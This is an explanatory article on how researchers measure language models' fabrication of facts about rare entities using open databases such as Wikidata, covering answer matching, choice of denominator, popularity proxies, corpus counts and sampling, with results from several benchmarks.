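# Measuring how often language models fabricate facts about rare entities, with open databases as ground truth

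## What does it mean to measure fabrication against an open catalogue?

Language models are programs that learn to write, and pick up many facts, from very large collections of text. They answer questions about well-known people, places and works fairly reliably. When the subject is obscure, they more often give false answers that sound just as confident. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking questions whose answers they already know. Free databases such as Wikidata, which list millions of obscure things, seem like an easy source of those answers.

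In *Rummel v. Estelle* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a life sentence for a Texas man who had committed three small frauds. Few people outside criminal law have heard of the case. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) discuss one answer to a question about its jurisdiction: that the case "applies to the state of Louisiana, United States". This would look plausible to a reader who does not know the case, but the correct value in their dataset, which they built mainly from Wikidata, is "United States". The method is attractive because anyone can compare the two without knowing any law. However, a program that only searched for the recorded value would mark the false answer correct, because it contains the words "United States".

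### Terms and catalogues

The Louisiana answer is a fabrication, a specific false claim that a model presents as fact. Much of the literature calls this a hallucination. An omission is a true fact that the model leaves out. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know." In a closed-book test, the model must answer from memory, without search or documents.

A rare entity is a real person, place, work, organisation or other named thing that texts seldom mention. The many rare entities together form the long tail. Outsiders can rarely count how often a model's training text mentions an entity, so they use popularity proxies such as page views. An open catalogue is a freely available structured database of entities and their attributes. It stores each fact as a statement, or triple, made up of a subject, a relation and a value, such as (*Rummel v. Estelle*, jurisdiction,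 United States).

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt, and uses "factuality" for correctness against an outside source. By these definitions, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is factually wrong but does not hallucinate if, after the Paris Games of 2024, it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. A model does hallucinate if it describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. A catalogue is an outside source, so a test against it measures factuality in this sense.

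The catalogues differ in scope and in who fills them. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a general catalogue in which volunteers and their software enter statements about anything from villages to court cases. Several others cover scholarly publications. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register an article's permanent identifier, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar combine such records with data on authors and citations, and DBLP covers only computer science. Other specialised catalogues include MusicBrainz for artists and recordings, Open Library for books, the Catalogue of Life for species, and registries such as PyPI for Python software packages. A package registry is the authority on which packages it offers, whereas a Wikidata entry summarises other sources and can be wrong.

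### The test in five steps

The tester begins by sampling entities. El Hamdani and colleagues took legal articles from Wikipedia's "Law" category and the categories just below it, found the matching Wikidata items, and used those to search Wikidata for more. The sampling method largely determines how rare the entities will be. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) drew Wikipedia titles at random for a benchmark named BeQu, but dropped articles shorter than 2,000 characters and entities with fewer than ten statements in Wikidata. These filters make the grading more dependable but exclude much of the long tail of rare entities.

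Next, the tester turns a record into a question, usually with one template per relation. In the legal test, the template for the relation "majority opinion by" is a question about who wrote a case's majority opinion. El Hamdani and colleagues used eight relations to produce 8,920 question-answer pairs. A template can lead to a wrong answer from a model that could otherwise give the right one. Without worked examples in the prompt, their models often named a state when the question about jurisdiction called for a country, and all of them swapped plaintiff and defendant. Worked examples fixed both problems, so some of the wrong answers came from how the models interpreted the question.

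The tester then puts the questions to the model and has to decide whether to invite it to abstain. This choice can have a large effect on the results. SaulLM, a small model with extra training on legal text, answered every question when its prompt contained five examples and no invitation to abstain, and it got 62.9% right. When the prompt also told it to reply "I don't know" where it could not answer correctly, it declined 39.8% of the questions and got 81.2% of the rest right. But its correct answers fell to 48.9% of all questions, because it also declined a fair number that it could have got right.

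Matching answers to the record is difficult because the same name can be written in many ways. El Hamdani and colleagues compared three rules. Exact matching accepts only the main name in Wikidata. Alias matching also accepts the alternative names that Wikidata lists, such as "U.S.A.", and fuzzy matching accepts any answer that contains one of these names. For Mistral-7B, a general model that tends to reply in whole sentences, the share of answers counted as correct was 8% under exact matching, 11% with aliases and 63% under fuzzy matching. A tester using only exact matching could therefore have reported that 92% of the model's answers were false, when the better figure was 37%. However, fuzzy matching accepts the Louisiana answer, so the researchers inspected such cases by hand and wrote extra rules to catch them. Some newer tests, including BeQu, use a second language model to make the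 comparison, which handles varied phrasing but makes mistakes of its own.

The last step is to compute a rate, and here the arithmetic is trivial and the choice of what to divide by is not.

### What to divide by

Suppose that a model receives 1,000 questions and returns 200 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 500 abstentions. Its fabrication rate is then any of the following:

- 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, as a share of all questions;
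- 300 out of 500, or 60%, as a share of attempted answers;
- 300 out of 800, or 37.5%, as a share of answers that were not correct (the wrong ones and the abstentions).

All three rates are legitimate, but they measure different things. Dividing fabrications by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks will get a false answer. Dividing by attempted answers gives the chance that an answer the model gives is false. Dividing by responses that were not correct shows how often the model guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it does not produce the right answer.

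The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose another model gets 600 of the same 1,000 questions right, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 150. Its fabrication rate is lower than the first model's as a share of all questions (25%) and far lower as a share of attempted answers (29%), but much higher as a share of responses that were not correct (62.5%). On this last measure, a model that gets 999 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that abstains on every question scores 0% despite being useless. A fabrication rate therefore means little without its denominator and the number of questions the model got right.

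### Accuracy and fabrication in current models

The same thing happens with real models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores both factual recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge. Its scoring applies directly to catalogue tests of rare entities, although its own questions come from academic and industry sources across 42 topics and don't focus on rare entities. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer closed-book, without tools, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test.

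The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. It defines the "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It also gives a net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Any two of these numbers are enough to calculate the rest. The table does this for four models, using figures from the leaderboard for Claude Fable 5.2 and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the others. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded scores, and the last column ignores partial answers.

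| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Fabricated, of answers not correct | Fabricated, of all questions | Fabricated, of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

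Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. It fails to answer only about 21 questions in 100 correctly, but it gives false answers to more than half of those. By the leaderboard's hallucination rate, it therefore looks somewhat worse than Opus 5.5, although it gives fewer false answers per 100 questions. The two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly and guess much less. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it answers very few correctly.

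This kind of rate also depends on the model's settings and on the questions. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort, where the model works longer before it answers, and 4% at medium effort. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and repaired faulty ones. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had put Argon's rate at 15% on the old set. It is 4% on the new set, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only moved from 51% to 50%, so old and new figures should not be compared. On the old set, Argon and Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43, so the net score alone would have hidden that Astra was 13 points more accurate and much more likely to guess.

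### Precision and recall in longer answers

All this assumes one question with one answer. When a model is asked to describe an obscure composer, it writes a paragraph with perhaps a dozen claims, and there is no fixed list of questions to count. Testers then use two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference source supports. Recall is the share of the facts in the reference source that the model mentions. Giordano and Razniewski point out that earlier methods such as FActScore, which splits a long text into single claims and checks each one, measured only precision. A model can score very well on precision by listing only two safe facts.

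Their BeQu benchmark measures both. The researchers prompted a model to list all the facts it could about an entity, as triples. For each entity, they assembled a reference collection from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A second language model, the judge, then labeled each claim as entailed by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them, or neutral, meaning the passages did not settle it. For recall, the judge checked whether the model's list covered each reference fact.

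None of the 20 models tested on 500 entities combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5 Nano reached 92.8% precision but only 8.9% recall, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with 64.0% precision. Part of this tradeoff comes from how often a model answers at all. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high cut the number of entities for which it returned nothing from 90 to 15, raised its recall from 17.2% to 30.6%, and lowered its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. An empty answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, far more than for any other kind of entity, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to answer about people.

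The judge accepted only 91.5% of statements taken from the Wikipedia articles themselves, so GPT-5 Nano's precision of 92.8% is about as high as this method can measure.

The neutral label raises a larger difficulty because it covers claims that have no counterpart in the source, whether or not they are true. BeQu's precision counts these claims against the model along with those that the source contradicts. The closed-world assumption treats a fact missing from a database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The 36% of Gemini 3 Flash's claims that failed the check would be a fabrication rate only under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, some of them may be true facts missing from the reference collection, and that share could be large for rare entities, about which people have written little.

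## How is an entity's rarity measured?

The most direct measure of an entity's rarity is its pretraining frequency, the number of times a model's training text mentions it. Testers usually cannot obtain this number, because the companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret. Many of these models were trained partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But developers filter the archive heavily before training, as Zhong, Yirga and colleagues point out in *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), so a count in the raw archive may be far from the count in the training text.

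A few developers publish the text they train their models on, so anyone can count how often an entity is mentioned in it. The research institute Ai2, for example, published Dolma, the text collection used to train its OLMo models. RedPajama is a public reconstruction of the data behind Meta's LLaMA. Mentions in such corpora are spread very unevenly across entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2 and finds that a few, such as the United States and France, occur very often, while most occur far less. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searches Dolma for the entities in a subset of Wikidata. About two-thirds of those with English names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

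### Counting mentions in an open corpus

The simplest method is to count exact matches of the entity's name in a corpus. Dolma fills 11 terabytes, so searching it requires an index in practice. Looking up 100 entities took He and colleagues 20 hours by scanning the whole text and 20 minutes with an index. Many researchers use Infini-gram, a ready-made index of several open corpora. It matches sequences of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, so names that differ only in capitalisation count as different strings. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses Infini-gram to count mentions of medical diagnoses, describes the practical limits. A query has to list each variant of capitalisation, with at most four alternatives in a clause. Two terms count as occurring together only within 1,000 tokens of each other, and the joint count is an estimate if either term has more than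 500,000 hits.

Small changes in a query can greatly change the count. Zhong and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 corpus for the titles of academic papers together with the first author's name. Papers with more than 4,096 citations averaged 661 hits when only the first word of each title was capitalised, but 18 when every word was.

Searching for an entity by name can undercount or overcount its mentions. A search for "Pelé" misses texts that call him Edson Arantes do Nascimento, so researchers usually search for every alias in Wikidata and add up the hits. But one of the aliases for the United States is "us", so the total would also include uses of the pronoun. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) therefore had GPT-4.1 remove every alias that commonly refers to something else.

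Different entities can also share a full name. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. A string search for an obscure river also counts mentions of its famous namesake, which makes the obscure river look common. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) found, in its test set of rivers, natural disasters and car models, that shared names become more common as entities become less popular. The miscounting is therefore likely to be worst for rare entities.

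The alternative is entity linking, in which a program decides from context which catalogue entry a name refers to. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) linked the whole of English Wikipedia this way, and added a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, the method distinguished sentences where "Buffalo" meant the Buffalo Bills from those where it meant the city. When the method was used to retrieve passages about particular entities, more than 97% of the results really mentioned the entity. With string search, that share fell as low as 27% as the number of retrieved passages grew.

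The main drawback of entity linking is computing time. Linking Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end processors five days. Mozafari and colleagues counted entities in 7.4 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as much text, which the same processors would need about 28 years to link. He and colleagues tried using language models to recognise names in Dolma, but the fast ones were imprecise and the better ones far too slow, so they went back to string search.

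Linkers also miss mentions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) excludes every entity with a count of zero, because the linker might have failed to recognise it. This is sensible, but it also removes any entity that is absent from the corpus.

Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions under all its names misses part of what makes a question hard, because the frequency of the name used in the question also matters. Nishida and colleagues asked models the same question under different names for the same entity. The open model Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of the same model, 23.7% of such question pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name in the question and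 the entity's total frequency under all its names.

### Popularity proxies

Testers who have only a popularity proxy can check it against counts in an open corpus, or against the questions that models get right.

Wikipedia page views are the most common measure, and Mozafari and colleagues tested them most directly. They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) and counted how often each appeared in the training text of OLMo 3. For the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, they compared these counts with page views from July 2015 to December 2024. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.755 over all 2,000 entities, but only 0.41 among the common ones and 0.10 among the rare ones. For rare people and places it was practically zero.

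The design exaggerates this contrast. It leaves out the 4,600 entities in the middle of each type, so the famous and obscure groups are far apart, and any measure that distinguishes them will correlate well overall. Within either group the counts vary less, which tends to lower the correlation. Still, page views seem good enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones but poor at ranking the obscure ones. If page views are used to divide the long tail into fine bands, the differences between bands may be mostly noise.

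Mozafari and colleagues also asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, and turned its answers into a ranking. The ranking correlated with the counts better than page views did, at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among rare entities. But the method took millions of prompts, and a measure of rarity based on a model's answers is not independent of that model.

Page views also depend on the language and the subject. Braslavski and colleagues found that views of English and Chinese Wikipedia pages had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but 0.16 for natural disasters. They concluded that popularity proxies are "not interchangeable".

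Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) makes it possible to check proxies for rarity against what models recall. Li designed this benchmark to estimate the size of closed models from the number of facts they recall. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 200 in each. Of the full set, 557 questions come from Wikidata, 345 ask about computer scientists, and GPT-5 wrote most of the rest.

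Li assigned the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing capability, from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in tier 1 if the smallest landmark answers it correctly, in tier 2 if the next one up is the first to do so, and so on, up to tier 7 for questions that none of the six answers correctly. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker landmark got right but a stronger one got wrong. The tiers therefore measure how hard a question is for models. Accuracy falls from tier to tier by construction, so the fall is not evidence about rarity. The correlations with outside counts are more informative.

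For the Wikidata questions, the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. For the 78 questions with page-view data, the correlation with page views was 0.77, and the number of language editions added nothing once Li accounted for views. Li's explanation is that language editions measure how widely the world covers a subject, while views of the English page are closer to how much people write about it in English, the main language of the training data. The sample is small. The result does not conflict with the 0.10 among rare OLMo entities, because the sample is not restricted to the rarest entities.

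The number of statements in Wikidata is a much weaker guide to rarity. Its Spearman correlation with an entity's frequency in Dolma was only 0.255 in a study by He and colleagues. One likely reason is that people and programs can add records in bulk, so an entity can have many statements even if hardly anyone has written about it. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, and fewer than 10% have an English Wikipedia article, which Braslavski and colleagues attribute to mass imports from another database.

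Citation counts are the usual proxy for the rarity of researchers and their papers. Among the 345 computer scientists in Li's benchmark, the correlation between citations and the share of models that recognised the person was about 0.58. Citations and the h-index, a related measure of academic output, together explained about 35% of the variation. A low citation count predicted obscurity more reliably than a high one predicted recognition. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognised by more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were recognised by less than a quarter. All of the models recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations, probably because he created the widely used software FlashAttention.

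At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unusual names. Some of the mismatches between citation count and recognition come from errors in OpenAlex. For example, it credits a computer scientist named Yan Jiao with 46,000 citations that belong to a namesake in another field.

Zhong and colleagues studied whether models can name a paper's authors, using citation counts as a proxy for how often the paper appears in training data. To check the proxy, they searched two open corpora for 6,048 papers, grouped into 13 bands by citation count. In the OLMo 2 corpus, the average number of hits rose from 0.02 for papers with at most two citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096. In RedPajama it rose from 0.02 to 85. But the median was zero in every band of RedPajama and in all but the top band of OLMo 2, so the averages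 reflect a small minority of papers, one of which had 37,453 hits. A paper with no hits may still be in the corpus, because a hit requires the exact title near one particular spelling of the first author's name.

They concluded that citations are a more reliable proxy than corpus counts, which are too sensitive to formatting. That may well be right, but it weakens the validation, which relied on those same counts. The validation shows that very highly cited papers appear more often in training text, but it cannot show that a paper with 30 citations appears more often than one with three.

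Search hits are no better a measure for obscure papers. A Google search for the title "Is this tragic or comic" and the author "H. White" returned 49.3 million hits for a paper that nobody had cited. After Zhong and colleagues removed the highest fifth of values in each citation band, the average stayed at around three hits in every band up to 128 citations and rose only after that. About 96% of the 1.92 million papers in their full dataset have 128 citations or fewer, so the number of hits is almost useless as a measure of rarity for nearly all papers.

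### Common entities and rare facts

All of these proxies describe an entity, but test questions are about facts. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but only a few say when it opened. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts facts by looking for sentences that contain both the subject and the value, under any of their aliases. This is approximate, because a sentence can mention both without stating the fact, but such counts are closely related to how well models recall the facts. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia answered 7.4% of a set of questions made from Wikidata, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together in the training text.

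Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions about its founding year. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Name | Founding year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

The gap grows from 4 points for obscure entities to 26 points for prominent ones. Li infers that recall depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the particular fact in a form the model can retrieve. Li did not count these documents, so this remains a hypothesis. The last row also includes only 39 questions, and Li selected questions to fill tiers of difficulty, which may have favoured hard questions about prominent entities.

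The kind of fact also matters. Models did about 20 points better on the founding years of journals than expected from the number of Wikipedia language editions, and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places. Li suggests that a town's founding year typically appears in one section of its Wikipedia article, while texts about its weather, sports teams and transport name the town without giving the year. Sorting questions only by the entity's popularity will therefore mix common and rare facts in each band.

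When a statement links a famous entity with an obscure one, the model's answer also depends on which of them the question starts from. In a test by He and colleagues, OLMo 2 accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

### How the sample changes the headline rate

Once testers have a measure of rarity, they must decide how many rare entities to include. A uniform sample gives every entity in the catalogue the same chance of selection, so almost all the entities in it are obscure. A sample stratified by popularity takes a fixed number of entities from each popularity band. A sample weighted by demand selects entities in proportion to how often people look them up, so it comes closest to what users are likely to ask about.

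To build the RiDiC test set, Braslavski and colleagues ranked the entities in each class by the 2024 views of their English Wikipedia pages and divided the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the views. For rivers, the head contains 81 entities, 0.2% of those with an English article. The researchers took 1,000 entities from each class, aiming for 100 from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail. They asked GPT-5 and two small open models to describe each entity, and a language model checked every claim against the entity's Wikipedia article. The articles did not support 26% of GPT-5's claims about rivers in the head, 37% in the torso and 50% in the tail.

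The same answers produce very different overall rates depending on how the tiers are weighted. The next table gives the share of GPT-5's claims that the article did not support. The last column averages the three tiers equally because each has a third of the views. This only approximates weighting by views, because every entity within a tier counts equally.

| Class | Tail only (close to a uniform draw) | RiDiC's own mix | Weighted by page views |
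|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Natural disasters | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Car models | 37% | 33% | 29% |

For natural disasters, the rate in the first column is almost twice the rate in the last, although the model and its answers are the same. An unsupported claim may be true but missing from a short article, so these are not yet fabrication rates.

All three columns also miss the rarest entities. Braslavski and colleagues excluded articles that were shorter than 200 characters or that Wikipedia's editors had marked as incomplete, because these contained too little to grade answers against. Excluding incomplete articles alone removes more than half of the rivers with an English article, and the roughly 385,000 rivers without one were never eligible. This method therefore could not grade answers about most rivers in a uniform sample from Wikidata.

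The authorship study sampled much more evenly, drawing up to 100 papers from each of the 13 citation bands in each of eight fields. Papers with at most two citations make up 37% of the full dataset but about 9% of the sample. Papers with more than 512 citations make up less than 0.5% of the dataset but about a fifth of the sample. Sampling this way gives Zhong and colleagues enough papers to compare the bands. But because models name authors more accurately for highly cited papers, an average over the sample would overstate their accuracy on the literature as a whole.

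*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for chance differences between samples. It draws a new random sample from Wikidata for every test, giving priority within each batch to less common types of entity, such as paintings, over very common ones, such as people. It also skips any entity with fewer than three usable statements, or with a missing value for any of seven popularity statistics, which include page views, links and the length of the Wikipedia article.

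The researchers estimated each question's difficulty by combining these statistics, weighted to fit the earlier scores of 34 models, with an estimate of how hard each kind of fact is. They then multiplied a model's accuracy by the estimated difficulty of its test relative to the average test. The estimate had a correlation of −0.40 with the scores on individual questions, so it captures part of what makes a question hard. Across ten runs of 150 questions per model, the correction reduced the typical spread in accuracy from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points and left the average at about 45%. The correction slightly reduces the differences between random draws from the same population, but it does not convert a rate for randomly drawn entities into a rate for the entities people ask about.

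## Does fabrication rise as entities become rarer?

Many studies, using different models and different measures of rarity, have found that models answer fewer questions correctly as the subject becomes rarer. Fabrication does not necessarily rise as a result, because a model that lacks the right answer can decline to answer instead of giving a false one. Whether it declines depends on the model and on which responses the test allows.

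### Early evidence on accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) related accuracy to the number of training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a relevant document names both Dante and Florence. The researchers used entity linking to find such documents in 2.1 terabytes of text, then put trivia questions to models trained on parts of that text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

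For each of 300 questions, the researchers read one document that mentioned both of the question's entities. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The number of documents mentioning both entities still predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one alone. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer correlated with accuracy.

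Questions about rare facts could also be harder for some unrelated reason. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had always had few. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, so the loss of relevant documents may not account for the whole drop. But the experiment is good evidence that frequency causes much of the difference in accuracy.

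Other studies found the same pattern using proxies for popularity. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues generated a set of questions called PopQA from Wikidata and found that models do worse on entities with fewer Wikipedia page views. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published WildHallucinations, which used entities that people had asked chatbots about. About half of these entities had no Wikipedia page, and models got more facts wrong about those.

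Most of this work measured accuracy, not fabrication. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one, so "I don't know" and a false name both counted as failures.

### What happens when a model can say "unsure"

*Head-to-Tail*, by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), is an exception because it counts false answers separately from abstentions. Its 18,171 questions come from databases of films, books and academic papers, and from DBpedia, a catalogue extracted from Wikipedia. Like RiDiC, it divides the entities of each type into a head, a torso and a tail that each hold a third of the total popularity, which puts more than 99.9% of films in the tail. The prompt asked for a brief answer, or "unsure" if the model was not confident, and gave an example of each. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgment on 98% of a sample of 840.

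The table shows results for GPT-4 and for Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

| Model | Popularity | Correct, of all questions | Fabricated, of all questions | Fabricated, of attempted answers | Fabricated, of answers not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40% | 23% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33% | 20% | 37% | 30% |
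| GPT-4 | Tail | 19% | 16% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 2 | Head | 16% | 30% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2 | Torso | 13% | 33% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | Tail | 6% | 39% | 86% | 41% |

As a share of all questions, Llama 2's fabrications rose as entities became rarer, but GPT-4's fell. GPT-4 answered far fewer questions correctly about rare (tail) entities than about popular (head) ones, but it also abstained more often, on 65% of tail questions compared with 36% of head questions. On films, its correct answers dropped from 59% in the head to 11% in the tail while its fabrications stayed at 15%, so abstentions accounted for the whole drop.

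The share of all questions that end in a fabrication equals the share not answered correctly multiplied by the guessing rate (the last column). The share not answered correctly rises with rarity for both models, so fabrication rises too unless the guessing rate falls fast enough to offset it. GPT-4's guessing rate halved between head and tail, while Llama 2's rose slightly, which accounts for the difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model with some internal sense of what it does not know will more often decline to answer such questions.

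When only attempted answers are counted, both models gave false answers more often about rare entities than about popular ones. The published figures show the same pattern for ChatGPT and 12 other open models. As a share of all questions, GPT-4's fabrications were less frequent for rare entities, but the answers it did give about them were less likely to be true.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how often a model guesses. In a hand-checked sample of 150 questions, ChatGPT's fabrication rate rose by 13 percentage points when the prompt no longer offered "unsure" as an answer. Another variant used the same template for the test question and the worked example of an answerable question. With this prompt, ChatGPT's fabrications about tail entities rose from 10.5% to 20.2% of questions, although its correct answers also rose, from 9.5% to 15.4%.

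### Naming the authors of scientific papers

In their authorship study, Zhong and colleagues gave models no way to abstain. They showed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers, spread over 13 citation bands and eight fields, and asked who wrote each one. The prompt included six worked examples and required a comma-separated list of names with no explanation. A program compared each list with the recorded authors and accepted a name if the surname and first initial matched.

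Papers often have several authors, so an answer can be partly right. The study's main measure of error is (H + U) / (M + H + U), where M is the number of correct names, H the number of false names and U the number of authors the model left out. If a paper has five authors and the model names five people, three of them correctly, then M is 3, H is 2 and U is 2, which gives an error of 4/7, or 57%.

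This is not a fabrication rate, because the error would still be 2/5, or 40%, if the model had named only the three correct authors. The study also reports a fabrication rate, H / (M + H), which is the share of the given names that are false. It is 40% for the first answer and zero for the second.

On the main measure, all three models had an error above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the error was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of false names follows almost the same curve, because the models gave about as many false names as the number of real names they missed. The table shows this share for some of the citation bands, averaged over the three models.

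| Citations | Share of papers in the full dataset | False names, of all names given |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 37% | 98.1% |
| 9–16 | 12% | 95.4% |
| 33–64 | 11% | 93.2% |
| 129–256 | 3% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.03% | 48.2% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 23.9% |

Most of the improvement comes at citation counts that very few papers reach. The share of false names drops by only five percentage points between the lowest band and papers with 33 to 64 citations, and 89% of the full dataset lies in that range. When the bands are weighted by their size in the full dataset, the average share of false names is about 95%. Citation count made little difference for most of the scientific literature because the models almost always failed.

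A regression that controls for field, year, title length and number of authors found that each doubling of citations cuts the odds of error by 34 to 36%. This barely changes the error rate for the most obscure papers. An error rate of 98% corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, and cutting those odds by 35% gives about 32 to 1, which is still an error rate of 97%. The same cut lowers an error rate of 50% to 39%. The 34 to 36% figure is an average over the whole citation range. Judging by the band averages, the odds of a false name fall by about a fifth per doubling between 3 and 64 citations, and by more than a third per doubling between 64 and 4,096.

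The effect had the same direction for every model in every field, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.55. The level of error varied more. GPT-4o's average error was 85% in physics and 97% in materials science.

The false author lists were often a plausible length for the field. For papers with a single author, the models named an average of 3.1 people in medicine, where large teams are common, and 2.1 in mathematics. Across all fields, they named an average of 2.5 people for such papers, of whom 2.3 were false. Even when GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author in 42% of cases and the tenth in 71%.

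These rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would volunteer false authors in ordinary use, because a model with no idea who wrote a paper could comply with the prompt only by naming people. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open how much of the error would turn into abstention if the prompt allowed the answer "unknown". They tried two other wordings on DeepSeek-R1, one that stressed care and one that cast the model as an expert, and the correlation with citations barely changed, but both wordings still asked for names. A false list also doesn't prove that a model knows nothing about who wrote the paper, since GPT-4o could usually pick the right list from four options.

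### When the model chooses what to say

The BeQu benchmark, by Giordano and Razniewski, lets the model choose which facts to list, and its prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the entity. In an early run, the researchers asked about the Donald L. Conner House, a historic building in the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 listed five facts and left out the architect, the address and the year of construction. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicted both claims. BeQu allowed Claude to omit the architect, whereas a test that asked only for the architect would have forced it to either answer or explicitly refuse.

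To study popularity, Giordano and Razniewski divided their entities into three bands by number of Wikidata statements and drew 200 from each band. For each model and band, the judge checked 1,000 claims for precision and 1,000 reference facts for recall.

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
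| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

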